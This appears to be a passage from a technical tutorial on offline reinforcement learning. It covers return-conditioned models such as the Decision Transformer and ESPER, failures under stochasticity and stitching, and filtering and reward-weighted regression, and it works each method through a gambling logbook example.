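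Chen and colleagues found that conditioning on the outcome helped most clearly on Atari, where data were scarce. In Breakout, a clone trained on the best 10 per cent of the data scored 28.5 and one trained on the best 40 per cent scored 108.2, while the Decision Transformer, trained on all the data, scored 267.5. On D4RL, where data were more plentiful, cloning the best 10 per cent did about as well as the Decision Transformer.

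Omori and colleagues tested this more directly by training a Decision Transformer only on the good trajectories. Its average score on the D4RL robot tasks fell from 75.4 to 72.9, while its average success rate on two robot-arm tasks rose from 86 to 91 per cent. The fall suggests that the bad trajectories had helped a little, but both differences are within the variation between runs. Bad examples seem most useful when there are too few good ones to learn from.

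### Requests outside the data

No line in the logbook has a result of +3. Conditioning on +3 therefore makes every product in the formula zero, along with the denominator, so the formula gives no answer. A trained network will still produce probabilities for the three actions, but it had no training examples with that result to learn them from.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the ideal conditioned policy earns exactly the return the user asks for under three conditions: the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, the requested return occurs in the recorded data from every starting situation, and the target falls by the amount of each reward received. If the user asks for the best possible return, the policy is optimal. For a model trained on limited data, their guarantee is weaker the rarer the requested return is in that data.

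This helps explain why random data was enough in Key-to-Door but not for the robots. Random actions open the door about 3 per cent of the time, so 10,000 trajectories contain roughly 300 successes. A robot that moves at random almost never runs well. In Emmons and colleagues' comparison, the Decision Transformer scored 3.9 and RvS 3.8 on random robot recordings, close to the 2.9 of plain cloning, while CQL scored 10.1.

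Users often request a higher return than any in the data because they want the model to do better than its data. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes the usual practice as setting the first target above the highest theoretically possible return. Chen and colleagues report that in Seaquest, requesting a return above the highest recorded one sometimes worked. But *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) found, in a test on a single situation, that the Decision Transformer had only a limited ability to find better actions than those in the data.

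*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested RvS and the Decision Transformer with increasingly high target returns, using recordings of a simulated walking robot. On the recordings with the lowest returns, RvS improved as the target rose until it was near the highest return in the data, and then its performance dropped sharply. The Decision Transformer stayed near its best performance however high the target went.

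The researchers suspected that the Decision Transformer was disregarding the impossible targets. Because it receives the return and the situation as separate tokens, it can give the return little weight and still predict a sensible action. To test this, they joined each return and situation into a single token, so that the model could no longer use one without the other. The altered model's performance then dropped at high targets, as it does with RvS. Setting the target too high is therefore fairly safe with a standard Decision Transformer, but only because the model stops responding to the target.

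Targets within the range of the data can fail too. Emmons and colleagues trained RvS on recordings from a middling and an expert walking policy, whose returns fell into two groups with a gap between them. A target of 100 produced a return of 70, and a target of 110 produced 105. The model could imitate one policy or the other but nothing in between, and nobody could tell from the recordings alone which target would make it imitate the expert. They had to tune the target for each task by running the trained policy, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

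An excessive request does less harm in Schmidhuber's original scheme, because the system tries it, sees what it gets and trains on the result. This practice may not be enough after a very poor start. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) tested a version of the Decision Transformer that learns first from a fixed record and then from its own experience, using the same supervised loss. This version made no meaningful progress after starting from recordings of robots acting randomly, while versions that switched to reinforcement learning updates recovered.

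## When does asking for a good outcome produce a bad action?

The highest result in the logbook is +5, and only the big gamble ever leads to it. A model asked for +5 therefore takes the big gamble every time and averages −5. A plain imitator, which ignores results, averages −2.17. A larger network or a longer logbook would not help, because the model already reproduces exactly what the gambler did whenever the result was +5.

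### How conditioning selects lucky cases

Conditioning on +5 means learning only from the lines that end in +5. One of the logbook's six lines remains, and in it the big gamble wins. The line where the same action lost 15 is excluded, so the big gamble never fails in the remaining data.

The requested result is the only one whose probability appears in the formula for the conditioned policy, p(a | s, R) ∝ p(a | s) p(R | s, a), so the size of the other results has no effect. If the big gamble's loss grew from 15 to 15,000, a model asked for +5 would still take it every time, and its average result would fall from −5 to −7,497.50.

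| Request | What the model does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | Always the big gamble | −5 |
| +1 | Safe 2/3, small gamble 1/3 | −0.17 |
| −6 | Always the small gamble | −2.5 |
| −15 | Always the big gamble | −5 |

Asking for the best result produces the same behaviour as asking for the worst, and no request makes the model play safe every time. This problem can arise even when the expert has no hidden knowledge, since the gambler chooses before the coin lands and cannot foresee the result. It therefore differs from self-delusion, in which an imitator treats its own choice as evidence of what the expert knew.

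Standard tests rarely reveal the problem. Paster and colleagues point out that the Atari games and simulated robots in most of these tests are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so a series of actions that earned a high return once will earn it again. Driving a car or holding a conversation is less predictable.

### When a request is reliable

The same researchers prove which requests a conditioned model can reliably fulfil. Let τ be a trajectory and I(τ) the outcome that serves as its label, such as its return. A request z is *consistently achievable* if a model asked for z produces z every time. For a model that has learned the data perfectly, and a z that occurs in the data, this is true if and only if, at every step t,

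p(s_t | s₀, a₀, … , a_{t−1}) = p(s_t | s₀, a₀, … , a_{t−1}, I(τ) = z)

The left side is the probability of the next situation given everything that has happened so far. The right side is the same probability among the recorded trajectories that ended in z. They are equal when also knowing the outcome doesn't help you predict how the environment will respond.

In the logbook, the result counts as the next situation. The big gamble ends in −15 half the time, but never among the lines that ended in +5, so +5 is not consistently achievable. Neither is +1, because the small gamble ends in +1 half the time overall but every time among the lines that ended in +1.

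The proof compares the model's own runs with the recorded trajectories that ended in z. The probability of a run is the product of the model's action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Training makes the action probabilities match those trajectories. If the equation holds, the response probabilities match them too, so the model's runs follow the same distribution as those trajectories and all end in z. Conversely, if all the model's runs end in z, selecting the runs that end in z removes nothing, so knowing z cannot change how the environment appears to respond. An early draft of the theorem used only the latest situation and action. Other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected version uses the whole history and a model that remembers it.

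Many environments are only slightly random, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on the damage in such cases. Suppose a task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. At each step, the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε. From every starting situation, at least a share α of the recorded trajectories earned the requested return. If the target also falls by each reward received, the model's average return is below the request by at most

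ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If there are ten steps, one trajectory in ten achieved the requested outcome, and the chance of a surprise is one in a thousand, the limit is 1.2 out of a possible 10. If the chance of a surprise is one in a hundred, the limit is 12, which guarantees nothing because it is above the maximum of 10.

A little randomness can do real harm when the data policy is bad. In one of the paper's examples, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, say, and a bad action does so with probability 0.01. The reward is otherwise 0. The data policy took the good action only 1 per cent of the time, so the two actions produce equally many rewards of 1 in the data, on average (0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01). A model asked for 1, the better of the two possible results, therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, when always taking the good action would average 0.99.

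### Labelling actions with their average result

Since the theorem covers any kind of label, one remedy is to keep the training method and change the label. In the logbook, this means replacing each line's result with the average result of its action:

- Average result: +1. Action: safe.
- Average result: −2.5. Action: small gamble.
- Average result: −5. Action: big gamble.

A model asked for +1 now plays safe every time and earns +1. When asked for −5, it takes the big gamble and averages −5. The new label meets the theorem's condition, because a line's −5 label does not reveal whether its gamble won.

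We only need to sort the logbook's lines by action to find these averages. But long trajectories rarely repeat exactly, so a program has to learn which ones show the same behaviour. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), does this in three phases.

In the first phase, a network assigns each whole trajectory to a cluster, and two other networks help train it. An action predictor uses the cluster to predict what the player did. The clustering network's loss falls when these predictions are accurate, which favours grouping trajectories by behaviour. An environment predictor uses the cluster to predict how the environment responded, and the clustering network's loss rises when those predictions are accurate. If winning gambles went into one cluster and losing gambles into another, the environment predictor could predict the result from the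 cluster, and the loss would rise.

In the second phase, the program estimates the average return of each cluster. In the third, it trains an ordinary return-conditioned model, replacing each trajectory's own return with its cluster's average.

The researchers tested ESPER on the original gambling environment, on Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to block the right-hand column, and on a simplified version of 2048. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together to make larger numbers, and a new tile appears in a random place after each move. In the simplified version, the player earns 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The best possible average is 1 in all three tasks.

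| Task | ESPER | Return conditioning (Decision Transformer) | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.0 | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

These scores are averages over three runs, using the best target return for each conditioned model. In Connect Four, conditioning on a win keeps the games that the player who always uses the right-hand column happened to win. The size of ESPER's lead there is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, return conditioning never averaged more than 0.2. A version with a simpler network scored 0.24.

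In the game 2048, using twenty times as much data did not improve return conditioning, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested ones. The researchers also trained ESPER on the gambling task with different settings, and the versions whose clusters helped the environment predictor performed worse, as the theorem implies.

ESPER does not reduce performance when there is little randomness. It averaged 64.2 on the nine D4RL robot data sets, compared with 62.7 for the Decision Transformer. In a fully predictable environment, each trajectory can have its own cluster, whose average return is that trajectory's return. However, ESPER needs an environment predictor that works reasonably well, and training networks against each other is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Its final performance also varies with the clusters it finds.

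Li, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, argue that traffic is often too complicated for this approach. The same turn can end well or badly depending on whether another driver is cautious or aggressive. They train one network to forecast the return without information about how the traffic responded to the last action, and another to forecast it with that information. A large difference between the forecasts means events outside the car's control changed the likely result.

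Their program divides each recording at these moments. In predictable stretches, the label is the reward up to the next division. Uncertain stretches have no return label, so the model imitates the recorded driver. In the driving simulator CARLA, this method's driving score beat strong alternatives by 5.2 points in familiar scenarios and 6.5 in new ones. But imitation is a sensible fallback only if the recorded drivers are good. A model that imitated the gambler in the logbook would gamble two times out of three.

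### Good returns that hardly ever occur

Even without randomness in the environment, a request can fail because the data contain too few trajectories with the necessary return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the first move leads to one of two branches, and the first mistake in either branch ends the rewards. In the better branch, each correct move earns 1, but the recorded player makes it only a tenth of the time. In the worse branch, each correct move earns 0.5, and the player makes it half the time.

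The player can get a return of 3 by making three correct moves in the better branch, which has a probability of one in a thousand, or six in the worse branch, which has a probability of one in 64. A model asked for a return of 3 therefore usually chooses the worse branch. To make it usually choose the better one, a user would have to ask for more than the worse branch's maximum return. In a 20-move game, that means asking for more than 10, and fewer than one in ten billion recorded trajectories would have a return that high.

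A method that learns values needs only examples of the separate moves. From these it can learn that correct moves in the better branch earn more, even if its data contains no long run of them.

The researchers found a similar problem in a simulation where a point wandered randomly around a plane. It earned 1 per step inside a central goal and lost 1 per step in a ring around it. The ring was larger than the goal, so random paths that reached the goal usually lost more than they gained, and models conditioned on the return never learned to earn a positive total. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the models performed well.

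### Joining parts of different trajectories

A record may contain every step of a good plan without any single trajectory containing them all. Combining useful parts of different trajectories is called *stitching*, and return-conditioned models generally cannot do it.

Suppose a robot's recordings come in two groups. In the first, the robot starts at the front door. Half the time it goes to a dead end, and half the time it goes to the hall, where it always turns the wrong way. In the second, it starts at the side door, goes through the hall and reaches a prize worth 1. Together, the recordings show how to get from the front door to the prize, but no single recording shows the whole route. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse an example with this structure.

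No recording that starts at the front door earned anything, so a request for 1 there has no matching examples. Given a request for 0, the model goes to the hall half the time, then turns the wrong way because the request is still 0. If the user changed the request to 1 in the hall, the model would reach the prize half the time. That change would not help a Decision Transformer, which also takes the earlier steps as input, because no recording that began at the front door ended with the prize.

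A value-based method would first learn from the side-door recordings that being in the hall can lead to 1. It would then learn that going from the front door to the hall is also worth 1.

The researchers built a simulated maze to test whether a neural network could stitch anyway by generalising. RvS, whose only information about the maze is the current situation, did almost as well as the value-based methods when all the recordings from the starting area led towards the second group's path. The Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added recordings that led from the starting area in another direction, RvS failed too. This suggests that it had succeeded earlier by following the data policy until it reached situations from which other recordings led to the goal.

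Value-based methods outperformed return conditioning on most of the standard data sets in the paper. Their lead was largest in mazes, where success required stitching. The Decision Transformer did better with only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, but the value-based methods caught up when given 5,000 trajectories.

One remedy is to update the request at every step. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) always ask for the highest return that any recorded trajectory earned from the current situation. In the robot example, the request rises from 0 to 1 in the hall, so the robot gets the prize half the time. A version that looks several steps ahead can also fix the first move. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough steps, it finds the best policy the data support.

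On the nine D4RL robot data sets, the basic version raised RvS's average score to 66.9, from 58.2 with the best of three fixed targets. It raised the Decision Transformer's average only from 74.7 to 76.4. In two medium-sized mazes, RvS scored below 1 out of 100 with or without the change. A version that also used learned values averaged 85.0 on the robot data sets, so the basic version still lacked much of the benefit of value learning.

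This remedy makes a model more vulnerable to luck. The highest return in the logbook is +5, so the request would always be +5 and the model would always take the big gamble. Liu and colleagues prove that their policy never does worse than one that follows an ordinary request, but the result cannot extend to payoffs like the logbook's, where an ordinary request for +1 averages −0.17 and the new method would average −5.

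Conditioning on the advantage can help with both luck and stitching. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does on average than the data policy from the same situation. The logbook's data policy averages −2.17, so the advantage is +3.17 for "safe", −0.33 for the small gamble and −2.83 for the big one. A model conditioned on the highest advantage chooses "safe".

ACT, a method from Gao and colleagues, first learns values from the record. It then labels every recorded action with its estimated advantage and trains a transformer to predict actions from those labels. Another network estimates the highest advantage available in each situation, and ACT uses that estimate as the request, so the user does not have to choose a target.

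How much luck affects the label depends on how the program estimates the advantage. One of the paper's two estimators subtracts the learned value of the situation from the learned value of the action, which averages out luck. The other uses the rewards that followed in the recording. At one extreme setting, it equals the trajectory's return minus the learned value of the situation, so a lucky gamble gets a high label again. Both estimators depend on learned values, which the Decision Transformer was designed to avoid.

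### Avoiding plans that need several good moves

A conditioned model can also be too cautious. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* illustrates this with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they pick next. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose the recorded players choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, because they still have to pick two more diamonds, while those who start with a heart win half the time. Players who started with a heart therefore make up two thirds of the winners, so a model asked for a win starts with a heart two thirds of the time.

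If the model started with a diamond, it would always win, because every recorded win from that point continues with two more diamonds, and the model would copy them. But its first move depends on how the random players would have continued, even though the model itself would continue much better. The paper calls this mismatch *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model wins two thirds of its games, compared with three eighths for the random players, but it could win all of them by always starting with a diamond.

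In the same way, a model trained on beginners' chess games might avoid a strong sacrifice because most beginners who tried it lost, even if the model could find the right moves afterwards.

### Retraining on the model's own actions

The paper's remedy is to let the model play, train it on the games it wins and repeat. In the card game, the first few rounds go as follows:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
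|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model, round 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Model, round 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Model, round 3 | 67% | 83% |
| Model, round 4 | 80% | 90% |
| Model, round 5 | 89% | 94% |

From the second round on, the data come from a player that follows a diamond with two more, so starting with a diamond no longer looks like a mistake. The paper proves that this process converges to the best possible policy if the game has a limited length and a finite number of situations and actions, the first policy gives every action some probability, and the result is either success or failure.

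Retraining can also remove the effect of luck if the request is sensible. In the logbook example, a model asked for +1 plays safe two thirds of the time in the first round, four fifths in the second and eight ninths in the third. "Safe" always earns +1, while the small gamble does so only half the time, so the model chooses the small gamble less often each round. But a model asked for +5 will keep taking the big gamble forever, because nothing else can earn +5. Retraining maximises the chance of the requested result, which can be very different from maximising the average result.

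Researchers trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, asked it to win against a random opponent, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then to 0.83. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had moved first in all the games used for retraining. The paper's measure of incoherence fell after the first retraining and rose again after the second, ending above its starting value when the model moved first and below it when the model moved second. This does not contradict the proof, which guarantees only that incoherence will disappear in the long run, but it makes it less clear that reduced incoherence caused the better play.

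The paper also tried retraining as a cure for self-delusion, in a game where experts knew the code of a padlock and the model did not. Retraining mainly improved the model's predictions about whether its guesses would open the lock, reducing the error from 1.39 to 0.18. The model found the right code only slightly more often, 17.1 per cent of the time instead of 16.3.

Retraining requires the model to act, but people may have chosen a fixed record because acting was too dangerous or expensive. It also requires some initial successes, since a model that never wins has no winning games to train on.

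### When repetition makes a policy worse

A system that learns several goals at once often relabels each attempt with the outcome it produced, as in upside-down reinforcement learning. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) proves that repeating this process can make the system worse at a goal in every round.

A simplified version of one of their tests shows how. Suppose a robot throws balls at two bins. A hard throw lands in the far bin 70 per cent of the time and in the near bin the other 30 per cent. A soft throw lands in the near bin 40 per cent of the time and otherwise misses both. The robot starts with the best policy for each goal, which is to throw hard for the far bin and softly for the near one. It practises both goals equally often.

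Of 100 throws, half are hard and half are soft. Fifteen of the hard throws and 20 of the soft ones land in the near bin. The robot then imitates these 35 successes, so when someone asks for the near bin, it throws hard 43 per cent of the time. Its success rate at the near bin falls from 40 to 36 per cent, then to 33 per cent after another round. In the long run the robot always throws hard, and its success rate approaches 30 per cent.

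Eysenbach and colleagues explain this by splitting each round into an averaging step and an improvement step. The averaging step pools the actions that the system took for all its goals:

pooled policy(a | s) = sum over goals g of p(g | s) × old policy(a | s, g)

The improvement step then gives more weight to actions that are likely to reach the requested goal:

new policy(a | s, g) ∝ pooled policy(a | s) × value of a for goal g

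The improvement step always produces a policy at least as good as the pooled one, but the pooled policy can be much worse than the one the system already had for that goal. In the example, pooling adds hard throws meant for the far bin, and the difference between 30 and 40 per cent is too small for the improvement step to remove them.

Their remedy, normalised outcome-conditioned cloning, also trains a plain imitator on the pooled actions. It divides the conditioned policy by the imitator's policy, then multiplies by the old policy for the requested goal. The division cancels the pooled frequencies and leaves weights in the ratio of 30 to 40, the two throws' chances of reaching the near bin. The robot's old policy for that bin never throws hard, so the new one doesn't either. The full proof that the method approaches the best policies also requires discarding attempts that would have been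 much more or less likely under the other goal's policy, a step the researchers left out of their main experiments.

On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement from normalising was only 3 per cent. It rose to 149 per cent when the researchers made some actions much more common than others in the data, and to 62 per cent when they did the same with the goals. Pooling does little damage if different goals involve different situations or call for similar actions. When the actions are similar, pooling can help by giving the system more examples to learn from.

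With a single goal, the system doesn't pool experience from different goals. Eysenbach and colleagues show that if it collects all its new experience while pursuing that goal, and its updates are exact, repeating the process leads to the best policy for that goal, as in the card game.

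## How do filtering and reward weighting use outcomes?

A user who will only ever ask for good results doesn't need a model that can produce every kind of result. The preference can go into the training loss instead, by changing how much each recorded action counts:

loss = −[ w₁ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + wₙ log π(aₙ | sₙ) ]

Plain imitation gives every example a weight of 1. *Filtering* gives a weight of 1 to examples whose outcome passes a threshold and 0 to the others. *Reward-weighted regression* gives larger weights to examples with higher rewards. All three are forms of imitation, since the model learns to predict recorded actions from situations and never receives the outcome as an input.

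The policy with the lowest loss now matches the weighted frequencies. If "safe" makes up a third of the lines but carries half of the total weight, the model plays safe half the time. In symbols,

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) × (average weight of the examples in which action a follows situation s)

where μ is the data policy. An action that never occurs in the record still has zero probability, as it does under conditioning. For the other actions, the outcome depends on how the training program turns results into weights.

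### Filtering

If we keep only the logbook lines with a result of +1 or more, four of the six remain: two with "safe", one with the small gamble and one with the big gamble. An imitator trained on these four lines averages −1.38, the same as a model conditioned on any result above zero.

A stricter filter does worse here. With a threshold of +5, the learned policy always takes the big gamble, as it does when conditioned on +5.

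In longer tasks, a filter usually judges whole trajectories. It gives every step of a successful trajectory a weight of 1, including the mistakes, and every step of a failed trajectory a weight of 0, including the good moves. Filtering can still work well when luck has little effect on the outcome. In the simulated robot tasks, cloning the best tenth of the trajectories did at least as well as the Decision Transformer.

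### Where the exponential weight comes from

A graded weight needs a rule for turning rewards into weights. The most common rule comes from looking for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the data policy. For a given situation, let r(a) be the average reward of action a, and let D(π‖μ) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the data policy, which is the average of log[π(a)/μ(a)] over actions drawn from π. The aim is to maximise

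J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β D(π‖μ)

where the sum runs over the possible actions, and β sets how much reward a policy must gain to justify each unit of divergence. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of μ(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(a) = β log[π*(a)/μ(a)] + β log Z

If we put this expression for r(a) into J, the terms containing μ cancel, which leaves

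J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π* ∝ μ exp(r/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories. Weighted imitation can reach π* by ordinary supervised learning, with each example weighted by exp(r(a)/β).

With β = 1 and each action's average result as its reward, the logbook imitator plays safe 96.8 per cent of the time and averages +0.88. Its policy has a divergence of 0.95 from the data policy, so J is 0.88 − 0.95 = −0.07, the highest J of any policy. Always playing safe would earn +1, but its divergence is 1.10, so J is 1 − 1.10 = −0.10.

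When β is very large, all the weights are close to 1 and the result is close to plain imitation. With β = 100, the imitator averages −2.11. As β approaches zero, the imitator puts all its probability on the recorded action with the highest average reward. It averages −1.56 with β = 10 and almost +1 with β = 0.1.

A very small β is a problem for a language model, even if the reward measures exactly what people want. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a model trained only to maximise reward would end up writing the single text with the highest reward, over and over. It cites experiments in translation, summarisation and other tasks in which such training made a model's output less fluent and less varied. The divergence penalty keeps the variety of the model's output close to what it was originally.

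### Reward-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal developed reward-weighted regression to teach robot arms which motor commands produce a desired hand movement (*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, 2007). They built on a 1997 framework by Dayan and Hinton. The robot acts with some random variation, and the program records each situation, command and reward. The program converts the rewards into positive weights and fits a new policy to the recorded commands, giving more weight to those that earned higher rewards. The robot then uses the new policy to collect the next batch of data.

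The weights have to be positive because the method treats them like probabilities. Peters and Schaal computed them with an exponential function and let the program adjust its steepness during learning. In a simple test with one input and one output, this made learning four times as fast and helped the program avoid getting stuck on poor policies.

With this method, a simulated arm with three joints could trace a figure of eight after about two hours of practice, using almost the same commands as an exact calculation from the arm's physics. A simulated arm with seven joints practised for about six hours. Its hand followed the desired path nearly as well, although its commands were further from the calculated ones.

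This version handled only immediate rewards, but other researchers soon extended it to tasks with delayed rewards. In 2021, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues first proved that repeating the procedure leads to the best policy, in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. Their proof assumes weights proportional to the return, fresh data in every round, and a policy that can take any form, so it doesn't cover neural networks or exponential weights.

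### Advantage-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression performed poorly with neural networks. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, changed it in two main ways. Their method, AWR, keeps a store of recent experience from several earlier policies instead of discarding each batch after one use. It also compares each return with what the policies in the store usually achieve from the same situation. Each round has three steps:

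1. The current policy acts, and the program adds its trajectories to the store.
2. A network learns V(s), the average return from each situation, by fitting the returns in the store.
3. Another network learns to imitate the stored actions, with a weight of exp((R − V(s))/β) for an action followed by return R.

Peng and colleagues derive this weight by maximising improvement over the data policy while limiting divergence from it. In that derivation, β enforces the limit, but they found that a fixed β worked well in practice. They also cap the weights because a few very large ones can make training unstable.

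The gain over the older method was large. The table gives average returns on simulated robots, with soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong value-based method, for comparison.

| Robot | Reward-weighted regression | AWR | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 5,067 | 5,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 9,297 |
| Hopper | 605 | 3,405 | 2,769 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 8,048 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 5,813 | 5,805 |

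AWR needed more practice than SAC to reach these scores. Tests that removed one part of the method at a time showed that the store of past experience and the subtraction of V(s) mattered most. When trained only on fixed records of a million steps from already trained policies, AWR matched or beat those policies.

Subtracting V(s) keeps a situation from getting more weight just because its returns are high overall. Within any one situation, it divides all the weights by the same number and leaves their proportions unchanged, so it makes no difference in the logbook, which has only one situation. Suppose the gambler also plays at a second table, where every result is 5 higher. Without the subtraction, a line from the second table has 148 times the weight of the matching line from the first. A network that can't fit both tables perfectly will fit the second well and the first poorly, even though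 the choice among the three actions is the same at both. Štrupl and colleagues likewise note that errors in fitting the policy count for more in situations with high returns.

### One result or an average

The derivation of the exponential weight uses each action's average reward, but a training program often has only the return that followed the action on one occasion. In the logbook, a weight of exp(result) gives 148 to the line in which the big gamble wins, 2.7 to each line ending in +1, and almost nothing to the two losing lines. The winning gamble is one line in six but carries 95 per cent of the total weight, so the imitator takes the big gamble 95 per cent of the time and averages −4.75, far worse than plain imitation.

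An exponential function grows so fast that a rare high result can outweigh many bad ones. For the big gamble, the average of exp(+5) and exp(−15) is about 74, while the exponential of the average result, −5, is about 0.007.

Changing β doesn't solve this. A smaller β makes the winning line even more dominant, and a larger one brings the policy back towards plain imitation. The best value, around 13, gives an average of −1.95.

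AWR's weights have the same weakness when R comes from a single trajectory, as with the noisier of ACT's two estimators. The winning big gamble then has an estimated advantage of 5 + 2.17 = 7.17 instead of −2.83. By default, Peng and colleagues partly replace R with learned values, which reduces the noise. Raw returns worked somewhat worse but remained competitive on some tasks. Their robots respond almost predictably to a given action, so their experiments are weak evidence about tasks like the logbook.

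The remedy is to learn the average return Q(s, a) of each action in each situation and compute the weight from that average. In the logbook, this gives the +0.88 from the derivation. This requires the program to learn values, as ACT does.

Weights proportional to the result don't have this problem, because an action's average weight then depends only on its average result. All the weights must be positive, so we can add 16 to every result in the logbook, which turns −15 into 1. The two big-gamble lines then have weights of 21 and 1, which average 11, the same as adding 16 to the gamble's average result of −5. The "safe" lines have a weight of 17 and the small gamble's lines average 13.5, so actions with better average results get more weight. The imitator plays safe 41 per cent of the time and averages −1.73.

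Štrupl and colleagues prove that an update of this kind never makes a policy worse. In a one-step problem like the logbook, its average result rises by

variance of the actions' average results / average weight

which here is 6.06 / 13.83, or 0.44. The formula also shows why the improvement is small. Adding a constant raises the average weight without affecting the variance, so adding 100 instead of 16 would raise the average only from −2.17 to −2.10. The user also has to know the worst possible result to choose the constant. If the gambler collected fresh data and repeated the update ten times, the policy would play safe 90 per cent of the time and average +0.62.

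Exponential weights are popular partly because they need no such constant. Peters and Schaal assumed that, under some technical conditions, any steadily increasing transformation of the rewards would leave the best policy unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The first action has the higher average reward. But if the weight is 3 to the power of the reward, the second action has the higher average weight, 11/3 compared with 3.

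### All the methods on the logbook

| Method | Safe | Small gamble | Big gamble | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −2.17 |
| Filtering, keeping +1 or more | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | −1.38 |
| Weight exp(result) | 3.5% | 1.7% | 94.8% | −4.75 |
| Weight result + 16 | 41.0% | 32.5% | 26.5% | −1.73 |
| Weight exp(average result of the action) | 96.8% | 2.9% | 0.2% | +0.88 |
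| Conditioning on +5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −5 |
| Conditioning on +1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | −0.17 |
| Conditioning on an average of +1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | +1 |

Only two methods earn a positive average, and both replace each result with its action's average. The ranking of the other methods depends on the payoffs. Conditioning on +1 does well because +1 happens to be the result that "safe" always gives.

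### Conditioning on success as a form of weighting

Filtering and conditioning have the same effect when there are only two outcomes, success and failure. Under filtering, the average weight of an action is the share of its examples that pass, which is its probability of success. The filtered policy is therefore

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) × p(success | s, a)

which is exactly the formula for a policy conditioned on success.

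Graded weights fit the same formula if success is random. Eysenbach and colleagues scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then label each example a success with probability equal to its reward. A model conditioned on "success" then has the same objective as reward-weighted regression with weights proportional to the reward. In the logbook, each line could be labelled a success with probability (result + 16)/21. A line ending in +5 would always be labelled a success, one ending in +1 would be 81 per cent of the time, and one ending in −15 would be 5 per cent of the time. Conditioning on this label gives the −1.73 in the table.

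Exponential weights correspond to a much stricter label. Korbak and colleagues shift the rewards so that none is above zero and define the probability of success as exp(r). For the logbook, this means subtracting 5 from each result. A line ending in +5 then always counts as a success, but one ending in +1 counts as one less than 2 per cent of the time, barely more often than one ending in −15. The reliable action nearly always counts as a failure, so conditioning on success favours the big gamble.

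The same definition connects weighting to the training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce text that a reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for diverging from the original model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy for this objective is a Bayesian posterior. The original model is the prior, which says how likely each text was to begin with, and the reward acts as evidence about which texts are good:

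posterior(text) ∝ original model(text) × exp(reward/β)

If the only requirement is that a chatbot never swear, the evidence is 0 for texts with swear words and 1 for all others. The posterior removes the texts with swear words and keeps the rest in their original proportions. We can approximate this by training the model, or by letting the original model write, discarding any text that contains a swear word, and trying again.

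Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, use the equivalence in the other direction. They condition a model on written feedback, such as a comment that some code is correct and efficient. They prove that the resulting policy is also optimal for reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, where the reward is the log probability that a response will receive that feedback.

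With this reward and β = 1, the exponential weight is the probability of success p. For single decisions, each round of filtering on fresh data multiplies the policy by p, so n rounds give μ pⁿ. One round of exponential weighting with β = 1/n gives the same policy, so more rounds have the same effect as a weaker penalty. This may be related to an observation in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original.

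The Bayesian formula describes the policy that training would reach if it fully converged. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet explain some patterns during training, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

### What differs in practice

Even where the formulas agree, the methods use data differently. Filtering discards everything below the threshold, while conditioning trains on every example. Graded weighting keeps every example, but steep weights can leave most of them with almost no influence. When the logbook's six lines are weighted by exp(result), the weights are so uneven that averages over them are about as noisy as averages over 1.1 equally weighted lines.

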